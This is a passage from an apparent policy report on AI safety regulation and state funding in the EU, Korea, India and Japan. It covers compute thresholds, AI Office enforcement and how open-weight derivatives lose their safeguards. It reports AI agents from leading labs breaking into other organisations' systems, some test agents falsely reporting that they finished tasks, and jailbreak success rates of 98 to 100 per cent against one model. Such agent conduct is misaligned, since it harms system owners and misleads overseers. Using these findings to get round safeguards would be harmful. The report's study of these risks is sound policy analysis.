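In the EU, by contrast, tens of models were likely to pass the regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months, Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but it had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

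It may seem odd that one threshold is too high and another too low when they differ only by a factor of ten. Part of the explanation is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose, to take an invented rate, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year:

- In the first year, a leading laboratory reaches the ability with 10^26 FLOP.
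- A year later, it takes 3.3 × 10^25.
- After two years, it takes 1.1 × 10^25, which is still just inside the EU rules but far below the other three.
- After three years, it takes 3.7 × 10^24, slightly less than Falcon 180B, and no law's compute threshold covers it.

A fixed compute threshold works worst for late developers. They reach each dangerous capability after others have found ways to reach it with less compute, so their models are the most likely to have the capability but fall below the threshold. A developer that starts from open weights needs even less compute.

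In the findings at the start of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepted that such companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but the law instructs it to keep them aimed at the frontier and at well-resourced developers. A new threshold that follows those instructions might cover more of Anthropic's models and still exclude a developer in Seoul that is behind the frontier.

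There is still a good case for compute thresholds. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Capability tests come later, and a developer that wanted to stay outside the law could run them badly. The EU combines a compute threshold with a power to designate other models, which seems the better design for covering developers behind the frontier, provided that EU officials are monitoring them. If the Commission raises the threshold, as critics want, the first developers to drop out will be those just above 10^25 FLOP, most of which are not the leaders.

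### Open weights and modified models in EU law

Developers of models trained with well under 10^25 FLOP can still have lighter duties in the EU. The EU treats models above roughly 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, and Falcon 180B and EXAONE 4.0 were both trained with many times that much compute. The provider of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but these duties don't include testing for dangerous abilities.

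Developers that publish their weights can be exempt from some duties, mainly preparing documentation for regulators and customers. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the licence must be free and open-source, the model must be free of charge, and its parameters, architecture and usage information must be public. Systemic-risk models get no exemption, which is sensible because letting anyone download a dangerous model doesn't make it safer.

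The rules for derivative models are less convincing. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The modifier often doesn't know that figure. In that case, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the cut-off is a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) otherwise.

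A hypothetical start-up in Bengaluru that trains an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens of Indian-language text would use about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the original was an ordinary model whose training compute is unknown, this exceeds the cut-off, and the start-up would owe a provider's duties in Europe. If the original was a systemic-risk model, this is little more than one per cent of the compute that would make the start-up a provider, so it would face fewer duties for modifying the more dangerous model.

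The reasoning is that a small change to a very large model leaves it mostly the same, and the original provider remains responsible for it. That holds for many changes, such as teaching a model legal vocabulary, but not for training that removes a model's refusals, which changes the risk a great deal and needs very little compute. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* notes that when a modifier crosses the threshold on a systemic-risk model, the new version counts as a systemic-risk model too, and the modifier must comply at once, without the extra time that older models get.

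Korea's guidelines are broader. According to Eichen, a company can become responsible for a high-performance system by retraining a third of its parameters, changing its architecture, or fine-tuning it in a way that alters its risks. The fine-tuning provision would cover someone who removes the safeguards. Korea's rule is better than the EU's, but it applies only to systems that meet Korea's three tests, and no system met them when the rule came into force.

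The California and New York laws probably don't cover a small team that fine-tunes a very large model. Both define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the amount of compute that makes a model a frontier model, and such a team has not. The position is still unclear because both laws count the original training run as well as later modifications when they define a frontier model, so any derivative of a very large model might be one too.

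### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The office can demand documents, then evaluate a model with access to its source code, and finally require changes to the model or restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses a request for information can be fined 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher.

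The office had planned to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only when those weren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. But it used a formal power within about three weeks.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the companies. The requests came a few weeks after widely reported incidents in which AI agents from leading laboratories had broken into other organisations' systems. Boursorama's *IA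 : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that by 1 September the EU was seeking information from dozens of companies.

The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that it had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents' break-ins, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders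 to back full enforcement.

Four months is very early to expect fines rather than questions and warnings. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law's duties taking effect. None of the Commission's early cases ended in a fine in the first year, but platforms still began to take the law more seriously.

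There are not dozens of leading laboratories, so the dozens of requests must have gone to many companies behind the frontier. Mätzler's firm acts as the European legal representative of general-purpose AI providers, which only companies from outside the EU need, and this suggests that at least some recipients were abroad. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. A developer that received a request for a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would therefore mostly have had to answer questions about documents and copyright.

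Both targets named so far are in San Francisco, which is unsurprising because their agents caused the incidents. The office also has few staff. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team running two large investigations is unlikely to spend much time on a developer in Bengaluru that has done nothing to attract attention.

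### Mistral and its regulator

Mistral should be the easiest case for the view that law spreads safety norms. It is based in Paris, so it can't leave the EU market without giving up its home market. Its regulator for these duties is the AI Office in Brussels, not a French authority that might be lenient with a national favourite. It has also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

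The code's safety chapter asks for much more than the Seoul pledge. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory with a systemic-risk model must:

- write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it
- define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models haven't yet reached
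- go ahead with development and release only if it finds the risks acceptable
- send the office a report on the model before release
- give independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including ones with minimal safety restrictions

All this binds Mistral only if it has a systemic-risk model. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed Mistral among the companies that the rules for systemic-risk and other foundation models would affect, but didn't specify which group it was in. The size of Mistral Large 4 doesn't settle the question. Its training would pass 10^25 FLOP after 1.7 trillion tokens if all of its trillion parameters run for every token, but would need 33 trillion tokens if a twentieth of them do.

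Mistral arranged outside testing before it released the weights of Large 4, much as the code calls for, and the regulator may deserve some credit for that. But Mistral also had good commercial reasons, since it was selling the model to cybersecurity companies and early access is a normal way to win such customers.

Mistral may rank last in the Future of Life Institute's index because it reports to the AI Office and sees no need to report to anyone else. The code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is needed to reduce risks, so a company can comply fully and still show the public almost nothing. This might explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, but not why it chose not to answer the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the same code, but they publish their frameworks and answered the survey.

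American law doesn't explain the difference either. California's requirement that large frontier developers publish safety frameworks may not apply to Mistral, but it took effect in January 2026, more than two years after Anthropic began publishing its own.

Mistral may also have had no framework because the law did not yet require one for any of its models. Its leadership was unlikely to adopt one voluntarily. Arthur Mensch called the American debate about AI safety a cover for rivals' negligence, and he plainly doesn't regard a safety framework as a mark of a serious laboratory. The theory that companies copy those whose respect they want fits Mistral poorly, because Mistral presents itself as the alternative to those companies.

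Finally, Mistral may do less safety work. Secrecy and unusual opinions can't explain its failing grade for current harms, which rests partly on outside benchmark results. The index also stopped collecting evidence in June, before the AI Office could enforce anything and four months before Large 4, so Mistral might score higher in a later edition. Secrecy probably accounts for much of the current score, and weaker practice for some of the rest.

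If the AI Office found fault with Large 4, a recall would achieve little, because anyone has been able to download the weights since 29 October. The office could still fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for any provider with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million.

### What chip licences carry

American export licences for AI chips can reach developers that none of the four laws cover, because nearly everyone who trains a large model needs the chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the export of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42 in Abu Dhabi, on condition that the company met strict security and reporting requirements.

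Those requirements are meant to keep chips from being stolen or passed on to China. They overlap with one frontier safety practice, weight security, because a data centre that controls access to its chips also makes it harder to copy the models stored there. But they don't require anyone to test whether a model trained on the chips could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer could meet the licence's terms and still release an untested model, even with open weights.

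G42's safety framework came out at least eight months before the licence, so the licence can't have prompted it, although the hope of getting chips may have. Washington could also go further and make licences conditional on dangerous-capability tests. That would put more pressure on a developer in Abu Dhabi than European law can, since the developer can do without European customers much more easily than without chips. But the US government would then have to check the tests, which is much harder than counting chips in a warehouse.

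## Whether states that fund home-grown models ask for safety

A government that pays for a model can ask for things that no safety law requires. For example, it can make dangerous-capability tests a condition of the next delivery of chips. It doesn't need a compute threshold to decide who must run the tests, because the developers have applied for its help. They also depend on that help, and DiMaggio and Powell would expect an organisation in that position to do what its funder wants. Whether this spreads safety practices depends on what the government wants.

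South Korea offers an unusually good view of that, because its science ministry picked developers in a public contest with a points system.

### The scoring of the Korean contest

Korea's national foundation model project began in June 2025, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Its goal was a Korean language model that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, the AI arm of a games company. The state supplied chips and data. In return, the teams accepted regular evaluations, with teams eliminated after each one until two were left.

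Digital Today gives the points for the first round, and *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) gives them for the second.

| | First round, January 2026 | Second round, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (40 points) | 20 for thirteen widely used tests, 10 for five tests against a leading foreign model that the team had set as its target, 10 for a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA) | 25 for an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 15 for the NIA test |
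| Outside experts (35 points) | Ten specialists, who read technical reports and training logs | Expert committee |
| Users (25 points) | 49 expert users, including heads of AI start-ups | Included a panel of 200 members of the public |
| Where safety could earn points | One part of the NIA test | The NIA test or the experts' judgement, if anywhere |

In the first round, the NIA test was worth 10 points out of 100 and covered maths, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety. Korea's AI Safety Institute helped with the last two. Digital Today gives no separate figure for safety, but assuming the five subjects counted equally, it was worth two points. LG beat the average by more than four points on the user assessment alone, and a lead that size would then more than offset failing every safety question.

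The combined score also doesn't show how each model did on safety. LG and SK Telecom tied for the best NIA result, with 9.2 out of 10. On the same assumption, either could have lost 0.8 of its two safety points, or none. A hospital or ministry could not tell from the 9.2 how these models respond to a request for help with a nerve agent.

### Why the ministry dropped Naver

Naver was the only one of the five that had signed the Seoul pledge, and its safety framework was among the first outside the United States. The ministry still removed Naver from the contest on 15 January 2026, for a reason unrelated to the framework.

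Two teams left that day. NC AI had a low score. Naver scored well enough but failed a separate test of independence. The ministry wanted models that Korean teams had designed and trained from scratch, and it had ruled out derivatives of foreign models in its original notice.

The problem was in Naver's encoders, which turn video or sound into numbers that the rest of the model can process. Naver had written in its technical report that its video and audio encoders used the weights of an existing open model. It had also left those weights frozen, meaning that it did not train them further. According to the translated press conference transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung explained that outside encoders were common and that the problem was using them unchanged. A team could borrow open-source technology, but it had to reset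 the weights and do the training itself.

Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones made up a small part of the system. By then the evaluation was over, and the ministry did not consider the explanation. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, Naver accepted the decision and said it would not apply again, although the ministry had opened a vacant place to the eliminated teams.

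For security, the ministry wanted a model that Korea could operate and improve in any situation, without interference from a foreign licence-holder or a risk to state secrets. Training every part in Korea helps with this, and a team that trains a component knows more about it than a team that downloads it. But training in Korea doesn't stop anyone from using the finished model to plan a cyberattack.

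This contest gave independence much more weight than safety. A team could make up for lost safety points elsewhere, but Naver lost its place regardless of its score because it failed the independence condition, which concerned where a model's weights came from. The ministry's experts could check this condition properly because they had the technical reports and training logs. The ministry could have handled severe risks the same way, by refusing to advance any team that hadn't tested its model for help with biological weapons and by giving the experts the results.

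When a journalist asked Ryu whether the criteria would change for the second round, he mentioned finer scoring of how much training each team had done itself, and new trends such as physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). Nobody in the transcript raises safety.

None of this shows that the ministry held Naver's safety work against it, and Naver can still apply its framework to models it funds itself. But the ministry had that framework as a Korean example and could have asked the other four teams to write similar ones. None of the companies in the contest after January had signed the Seoul pledge, including Motif Technologies, the start-up that took the vacant place.

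### The second round

For the second round, the ministry based a quarter of all the points on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines nine tests of skills such as office work, banking tasks, coding and physics. One checks whether a model makes things up, which is an everyday safety matter, but none tests whether it refuses dangerous requests. Two reward abilities that would call for caution under a safety framework. A model that gets better at operating a computer through typed commands is also likely to get better at hacking, and a model that does well on very hard science questions may be more useful to someone making a weapon.

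The Korean models were still well short of the 95 per cent goal. 서 lists Motif at 47 points on the index, Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. A few days earlier, 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나*, had put the leading model, Claude Opus 5, at 60.7, which would make the goal 57.7. The three established teams scored between 51 and 61 per cent of the leader's total, although percentages of an index score aren't true percentages of ability.

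This gap is the best defence of the ministry's priorities, since a model so far behind probably adds little to what attackers can already get elsewhere. But the gap can shrink quickly. Motif has about 30 people, and according to 안, they needed about five months and 700 chips to match models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three of China's best-known developers. A government that waits until a model is close to the frontier before designing a test could have only a few months to do it.

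Early testing also matters because teams release these models to the public. Ryu said in January that the government wanted teams to release their results as open source. SK Telecom and LG released their second-round models under a licence that allows commercial use, and people downloaded SK Telecom's first-round model 30,938 times in one month.

All four teams did advertise their safety. 안, who read their technical reports in full, lists safety benchmarks among the strengths they put forward, along with maths, Korean knowledge and long texts. But the teams had built those safety benchmarks themselves, and when only the maker has run a benchmark, there are no outside results to check its scores against. 안's column shows how useful such checks are. SK Telecom, LG and Upstage had each independently tested some of the same foreign models, and where they overlapped, their scores agreed to within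 a point. The one clear mismatch came from a figure that LG had copied from a Chinese developer's announcement, which was three points higher than SK Telecom's measurement.

On 18 August the ministry kept Upstage, SK Telecom and LG and narrowly eliminated Motif, even though Motif ranked first on the index, so benchmark performance was not all that counted. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects Upstage, SK Telecom, and LG AI* (2026), the experts praised Upstage for planning to put its model into the web portal Daum and for working with a Korean chip company to rely less on foreign hardware. They praised SK Telecom for its results in maths and Korean and for real commercial use, and LG for its approach to AI agents and its plans to work with international organisations. The experts were evidently free to reward things that the government considered good for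 the country. Safety may have come up in their discussions too, but the article doesn't list it among their reasons.

It is also unclear whether the third round will be different. According to Nam, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", a phrase that could mean many things. In October an official responsible for the project said that the basic aim was to obtain an excellent model and that the ministry was working out the new criteria with the companies (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*), but companies have little reason to propose a test that could eliminate them.

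### The 4.7 trillion won frontier programme

By then the government had concluded that the contest alone would not produce a good enough model. It plans to start a second, much larger programme in March 2027. The budget is 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Participating companies have to raise matching private money. The two winners of the older contest were due to get only 1,000 chips each.

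The government will put in its share as equity, so it will own part of whatever it funds. Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first thought of giving the work to the two winners. He said that giving 10,000 chips to one or two companies would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry decided on an open call and an investment instead of a grant (서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*). Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, confirms that companies outside the current contest can compete. Naver could therefore return and bring its framework with it.

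In October, officials spoke at length about chips, ownership and fair access for start-ups. They also expected the state-owned Korea Development Bank to review the finances, because an equity investment involves such a review. In their reported remarks, they did not mention an equivalent safety review or promise to test the model for severe risks before release. That could still change, because the ministry had not settled its selection criteria. 이 (2026) reported in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* that the ministry would open the call only after parliament passed the budget, and would choose recipients around February.

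As a shareholder, the government could ask for test results and, with a large enough stake, could often block a decision, which would give it more control than it had when it gave a grant. But it would also share in the profits, which Ryu wants to pass on to the public, and an unreleased model earns none. Bae told parliament that failure could hurt the whole economy. A ministry that has said this in public will find it hard to hold back the finished model because of a worrying test.

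The case for safety conditions is much stronger here than in the older contest. Ryu's target is a model close to the best Chinese open ones, and with 10,000 chips the developer could well exceed the compute threshold in Korea's AI Basic Act. Bae also told parliament that the country needed the programme partly to respond to cybersecurity threats, as Lee reported. In July he had already announced a security-focused model for the public sector (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). Such models can help attackers as well as defenders, so the government would be deliberately funding a dangerous ability, though for good reasons, and would need to know the extent of that ability.

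### A safety institute without a veto

The government could find out through Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024. According to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, the institute tests the latest Korean and foreign models for potentially dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and the independent behaviour of agents. These tests are much closer to the hubs' dangerous-capability tests than anything in the contest's published scoring.

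The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, says it is not a regulator. He told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that the institute provides evidence but does not approve or stop releases. He said companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict some of its functions. He also said the institute had carried out safety evaluations for the national foundation model project.

A testing body without enforcement powers can still be useful, and companies may speak more freely to one that can't punish them. But someone else has to act on its findings. For an ordinary commercial model in Korea, that is mostly the developer. For a model in the national project, the science ministry could act immediately, because it decides who gets the chips. The institute belongs to the same ministry, as part of a state research centre for electronics.

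Kim's main complaint was that companies don't let the institute in just because it wants to evaluate something. He said it needs both diplomacy and formal rules to get access to new models before release. That is hard to arrange for foreign models, but it should be easy for models the Korean state funds, since the ministry can write early access into the funding agreement.

Testing is also getting more expensive. Kim said evaluators used to give a model separate security puzzles, but now they need to watch an agent find a weakness, get into a system and reach its goal, many times over. He has asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies could share, cut off from outside networks. The isolation is meant to keep a mistake during a test from spreading to real systems, which has happened to American laboratories. If the frontier programme set aside 1 per cent of its chips for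 this, evaluators would have 100 of the newest ones, but nobody has reported a plan to do so.

### What the institute has published

In December 2025, South Korea released the results of its first safety evaluation of a locally developed model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, which handles images or sound as well as text. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* reports that the evaluators used their own tools. The institute worked with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body that also helped run the national contest.

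Home-made tools make sense for a Korean model because, as Kim also points out, a model can behave differently in Korean and in English. But as with the teams' own benchmarks, outsiders can't easily compare the results with scores from San Francisco or London. Kim's answer is to align the institute's methods with those of other countries, so that a company tested in Seoul doesn't have to be tested again abroad.

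Kakao, which developed Kanana, was not one of the five teams in the national project. In May 2026 the institute announced that it had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. It published the models' names and the subjects of the tests, but no results. The safety ratings of most of these models, apart from Kanana's, remained unknown, according to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*.

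The explanation people in the industry gave 이 was that detailed results would have invited an awkward comparison between the models in the national project and those of the big American companies. If they are right, state funding made safety information harder to get. This is second-hand speculation, but the incentive is clear, because the ministry that wants its chosen models to succeed also has authority over the body that tests them. In June, Kim promised to publish nearly everything from then on, with some names hidden, unless the company concerned refused. A funder could close that loophole too by making publication a condition of funding.

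The institute has also worked on a map of AI risks, sorted by cause, who creates them and the stage at which they arise. It has discussed the map since July 2025 with the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and the two want to study national security risks in more depth (IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025)). Such a map could help a ministry decide which tests to require, but developers don't have to act on it.

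### Agreements with the American laboratories

The institute signed an agreement with OpenAI on 17 June 2026. The two will share methods for evaluating models in high-risk fields and plan joint tests using the institute's Korean-language data. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI already had agreements with the institutes of the United States, Britain and Japan. The science ministry had signed with Google DeepMind in April, and it signed with Anthropic on 18 June. The Anthropic agreement covers attacking AI agents in tests to find their weaknesses and sharing information about cyber threats.

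This may matter more than the contest for spreading safety norms. Staff in Seoul can learn how the leading laboratories test for severe risks and then use the same methods on models from LG or Upstage. The norms would spread through professional ties, with a government body as the intermediary, and wouldn't depend on any developer hiring from San Francisco.

The agreements are memoranda of understanding, though, which can guarantee little. The ministry signed its memorandum with Anthropic on 18 June, while US export controls were still keeping Koreans from the company's two strongest models. Five months later, Kim was still asking for access.

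### India, Japan and the joint tests

India also supports its developers largely with computing power. Under its national IndiaAI Mission, the government chose Sarvam in April 2025 to build a sovereign language model, and it also funds the BharatGen consortium. Both later joined the New Delhi pledge, which requires no severe-risk tests, at a summit hosted by the Indian government. Hosting gave the government a very good opportunity to ask them for such tests if it wanted them. The terms of their access to chips may be stricter than the pledge. In January 2025, India announced its own AI Safety Institute, organised as a network of universities and research bodies instead of a single laboratory. Early projects in the government's safety programme included detecting deepfakes and reducing bias, which are real problems in India but not the risks that capability thresholds address.

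In Japan, the economy ministry has subsidised computing power since 2024 through its GENIAC programme, and Sakana AI was in the first group of recipients. The Japanese AI Safety Institute opened the same year. By September it had published one guide to evaluating the safety of AI systems and another to red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. These guides could save a small developer a lot of time, but they are only advice, and companies that receive the subsidy are free to ignore them.

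The institutes also test models together, and one joint exercise included a model from a developer outside the hubs. Singapore led the exercise for the international network of AI safety institutes and published the results in June 2025. Members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Korean, Japanese and Telugu, using jailbreaks and questions about privacy, crime and intellectual property. They found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Both models had public weights, so the institutes avoided Kim's problem of having to ask for access.

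In the first half of 2026, Korea and Singapore tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. 이 describes their report as practically the first from the Korean institute with detailed figures. Agents that performed their tasks well often still mishandled data, and some reported finishing a task without having used the tool it required. These findings are relevant to any company about to give an agent access to its customer records. But the tests used well-known international models under code names, and did not cover the models that Korean taxpayers had funded.

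### Two budgets with nothing between them

South Korea has paid for some severe-risk testing through the institute's budget. In return for the money and chips it gave developers, it got performance, independence from foreign components, and some safety assessment, which counted for a small and unpublished share of the points. The evidence from India and Japan is thinner but similar. Both states support developers, and separately offer voluntary guidance or language tests. A developer in any of the three countries could use state-provided chips, do well in state evaluations, and still never learn whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

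Conditions on state support can be enforced. Korea enforced one against Naver, a national champion, though this caused a public controversy. A similar rule for severe risks would need few new procedures, since the institute already runs tests of this kind and the ministry already decides which teams advance. The ministry would have to specify which results disqualify a team and be willing to lose another strong team over them. It will next have this much leverage around February 2027, when it chooses companies for the frontier programme, because none of the applicants will have the chips yet.

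## Whether safeguards pass along with open model weights

South Korea dropped Naver from its national contest for using another developer's weights unchanged. Most developers outside the hubs face no such rule, and many start from somebody else's open weights. In 2025, for example, SK Telecom built A.X 4.0 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Sarvam built Sarvam-M on Mistral Small. The original developer has usually done some safety work, so a newcomer could in principle benefit from that work without repeating it.

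How much of it arrives depends on its form.

| What a developer can inherit | How it arrives | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | Inside the weights | Further training weakens them |
| Licence terms | As a text published with the weights | The next developer publishes under a different licence, or users ignore the terms |
| Documentation and test results | As a model card or technical report | They describe only the original model, and the next developer may not write new ones |
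| Safety classifiers (small separate models that flag harmful requests or answers) | As a separate download | Nobody runs them |

### Which models developers build on

Developers who adapt an open model now usually start from Alibaba's Qwen. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, and counted the derivatives that others made from them. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026, when almost all of that share was based on Qwen. The share based on European models, mainly Mistral's, fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent.

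Counts of Qwen derivatives vary by source. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000 in August. Hugging Face counted 151,448 that month, according to Constellation Research, and more than 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Few of these models matter much in practice, since 85.6 per cent of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The same article reports Hugging Face's finding that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in early 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, so developers inside the hubs also commonly rely on Chinese weights.

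A developer in Bengaluru may depend on Alibaba's safety work without ever having dealt with the company, which has no published safety framework.

Chinese origin doesn't seem to make people more likely to strip a model's safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examines derivatives whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. Of these, 57 per cent came from Western models, 38 per cent from Chinese models, and 1 per cent from models made in other countries such as the UAE and South Korea. Qwen made up most of the Chinese share, which the researchers attribute to how many people use it.

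### How harmless training weakens refusals

Developers usually train a chat model in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns from a huge amount of text. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. Many developers publish both the "base" version from the end of pre-training and the finished chat version, but only the chat version has been thoroughly trained to refuse dangerous requests.

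Suppose a start-up in Bengaluru takes a chat version and trains it further on ordinary customer-service conversations in Kannada. The conversations contain nothing harmful, so the start-up might expect the refusals to survive. Often they weaken. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful requests that get an unsafe answer ÷ all harmful requests in the test

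A chat model with good refusals complies with almost no harmful requests at first, but fine-tuning can change that even when the training data is harmless. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports results for three audio models fine-tuned on harmless data from four datasets. On two safety tests, the success rate of harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87 per cent. This is a worst case, because the researchers deliberately selected which harmless recordings to use. A start-up's ordinary data would probably do less damage, but the start-up would have to test its model to find out.

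Two studies from late 2026 help explain how harmless data can do this. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* used a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads a model's internal activity. After harmless training, the models refused less often, but the probe could still tell dangerous requests from safe ones. The models had apparently kept the information but acted on it less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* similarly proposes that training damages the mechanism that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Roh and colleagues found the same pattern in audio models, but they hold that in text models, further training overwrites the recognition as well.

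The disagreement matters for a small developer's budget. If the model still recognises danger, restoring the refusals may be fairly cheap. If it no longer does, the developer has to teach it more from scratch. Either way, the developer must first notice the problem. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that standard evaluations often miss this kind of damage. A test of how well the model answers customers in Kannada would miss it too.

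Qi and colleagues published the basic finding in 2023, in a paper whose title warned that further training could compromise safety "even when users do not intend to". *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four later papers that also found that harmless examples in standard training sets damaged safety. A developer starting today therefore has little excuse for assuming that a model's refusals will survive further training.

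The refusals may also be fragile before anyone retrains the model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused every dangerous request made directly, including requests about weapons and cyberattacks. But 98 to 100 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded. One of the jailbreaks had been public since the previous DeepSeek model and still worked unchanged.

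A derivative can therefore inherit known weaknesses along with the refusals, and a later fix by DeepSeek won't reach it.

### Licences and model cards

Licences often forbid harmful uses. The terms for one Emirati model, IFM's *K2 Think V2*, ban illegal activity and malicious content and make users solely responsible for what they do with it. Terms like these may influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they do little to stop anyone else. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Chinese researchers who allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

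Licence restrictions also tend to disappear from one generation of models to the next. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that derivatives tend to move from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes in conflict with the original terms. Those terms may still bind a person who downloads a derivative, but that person would have to look up the parent model to learn about them.

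Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives also tend to have shorter model cards than their parents, and that more of the text comes from templates or software. Only 67 per cent of the models had a card. The median card was about 238 words long, and the shortest had 11 characters.

At most 67 per cent of models have safety documentation on their pages, and the true share is probably much lower. This is less alarming because the total includes many small models, such as image sorters, that hardly need a safety report. But missing documentation is a real problem for a derivative that can write computer code or answer chemistry questions.

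Copying the parent model's documentation can be worse than having none. If Alibaba measured how often Qwen refuses dangerous requests and a start-up in Bengaluru then retrained the model, Alibaba's figure no longer applies to what the start-up is selling. The EU's rules on modified models may not apply if the change is small.

### Training on another model's answers

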